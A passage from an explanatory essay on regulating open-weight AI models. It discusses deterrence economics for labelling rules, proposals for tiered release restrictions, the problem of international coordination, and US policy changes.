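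| California's rule for download sites | Large, visible sites such as Hugging Face | People who exchange files privately |
| The FLUX filter clause | Paying customers and other known deployers | Anonymous downloaders |
| The EU code for general-purpose AI | Developers who sign it | Operators who change the model after release |

For an identifiable firm, even a small chance of punishment can be enough. Let $q$ be the chance that the authorities catch a violation, $P$ the penalty, and $G$ what the violator gains. Ignoring the law doesn't pay if:

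$$qP > G$$

Suppose a company would gain $20,000 by publishing an image model without labels, and 100 days of violations would cost it $500,000 in California. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, the expected penalty is $25,000, so the company would do better to add the labels. For an anonymous uploader with a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is $50. A fine ten times larger would raise that to $500, which would still barely affect the uploader.

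The chances are invented. Companies also care about their reputations and their relationships with regulators, which widens the gap, because someone using an anonymous account has little reputation to protect. Raising the fine mostly puts more pressure on people who were already likely to comply.

Download sites can affect anonymous users without identifying them. If Hugging Face removes a model, casual users have to look elsewhere. California's rule will add a legal duty to the company's own policy, but only for labels in generated media. It won't require Hugging Face to remove a language model because its refusals have been removed.

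Legal rules therefore keep wrapper guardrails in place for customers of firms that would otherwise remove them. They can lower $h$, the share of harmful requests that never reaches a guard model, when those requests go through identifiable companies. They have little effect on $h$ when people commit crimes with private copies on their own machines.

### Restricting the release itself

A government can find a model's developer even when it can't find the people who misuse the model. Training a leading model takes a lot of money and computing power, so few developers do it, and most of them operate in public. A rule that developers must follow before they release the weights doesn't depend on users choosing to keep a filter.

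Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers must demonstrate more safety before openly releasing more capable models. They argue that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence of safety, because abilities are advancing quickly and nobody can recall a model after the first disaster. They also object to leaving the decision to companies, because one developer can decide that a model is too dangerous to publish while another releases a similar one with minimal testing.

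This argument is strongest for models that could contribute to severe and irreversible harm, and weaker for everyday misuse, where the marginal risk of another release may be small. A general restriction on open weights would also cover models with very different abilities. Among the ten most downloaded text models in 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. California already applies a labelling requirement to image models of every size, but labelling a picture is much less demanding than proving that a model is safe to publish.

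A restriction would also hurt the people who benefit from open weights. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge these benefits but found few studies of their economic value. They cite estimates that open science is worth €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU economy, and that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Neither estimate measures open-weight AI, so they support the general case for openness but don't show how much a restriction on the most capable models would cost.

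The effect of a law also depends on what other countries do. Suppose five developers each have an independent 50% chance of publishing a comparable model. The chance that none of them publishes is about 3%. A law that stops three of them raises this to 25%, so a model still becomes available three times out of four. The law might delay this, which gives defenders time, but it would also push users towards developers subject to fewer rules. An agreement that covered all five would be far more effective.

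Such an agreement looked distant in July 2025, when Özcan and colleagues surveyed the field and found no international consensus on open-weight models. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services covered open and closed models but focused on content control, intellectual property and user rights. Britain had no rules aimed at open weights. The declaration from the 2025 AI summit in Paris endorsed open-source AI for the public but didn't address the particular risks of advanced models. It had 64 signatories, which didn't include the United States or Britain.

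US federal policy had moved away from compulsory rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order set safety standards and reporting requirements for advanced AI developers, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. That left open-weight models with a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A White House adviser had also publicly backed American leadership in open-weight AI. A government that wants the world to download its own companies' models has a reason to avoid release limits, especially if it expects Chinese developers to supply models instead.

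People disagree about release limits because they differ on how dangerous the next model would be in the hands of someone who modifies it, and on how long a limit would keep an equivalent model out of reach. A developer can provide evidence on the first question by testing a version of the model with its refusals removed. A government could require that test without banning open weights, and could reserve a ban for models that fail it. The requirement would apply to a company the government can identify, while the company can still keep the weights private.
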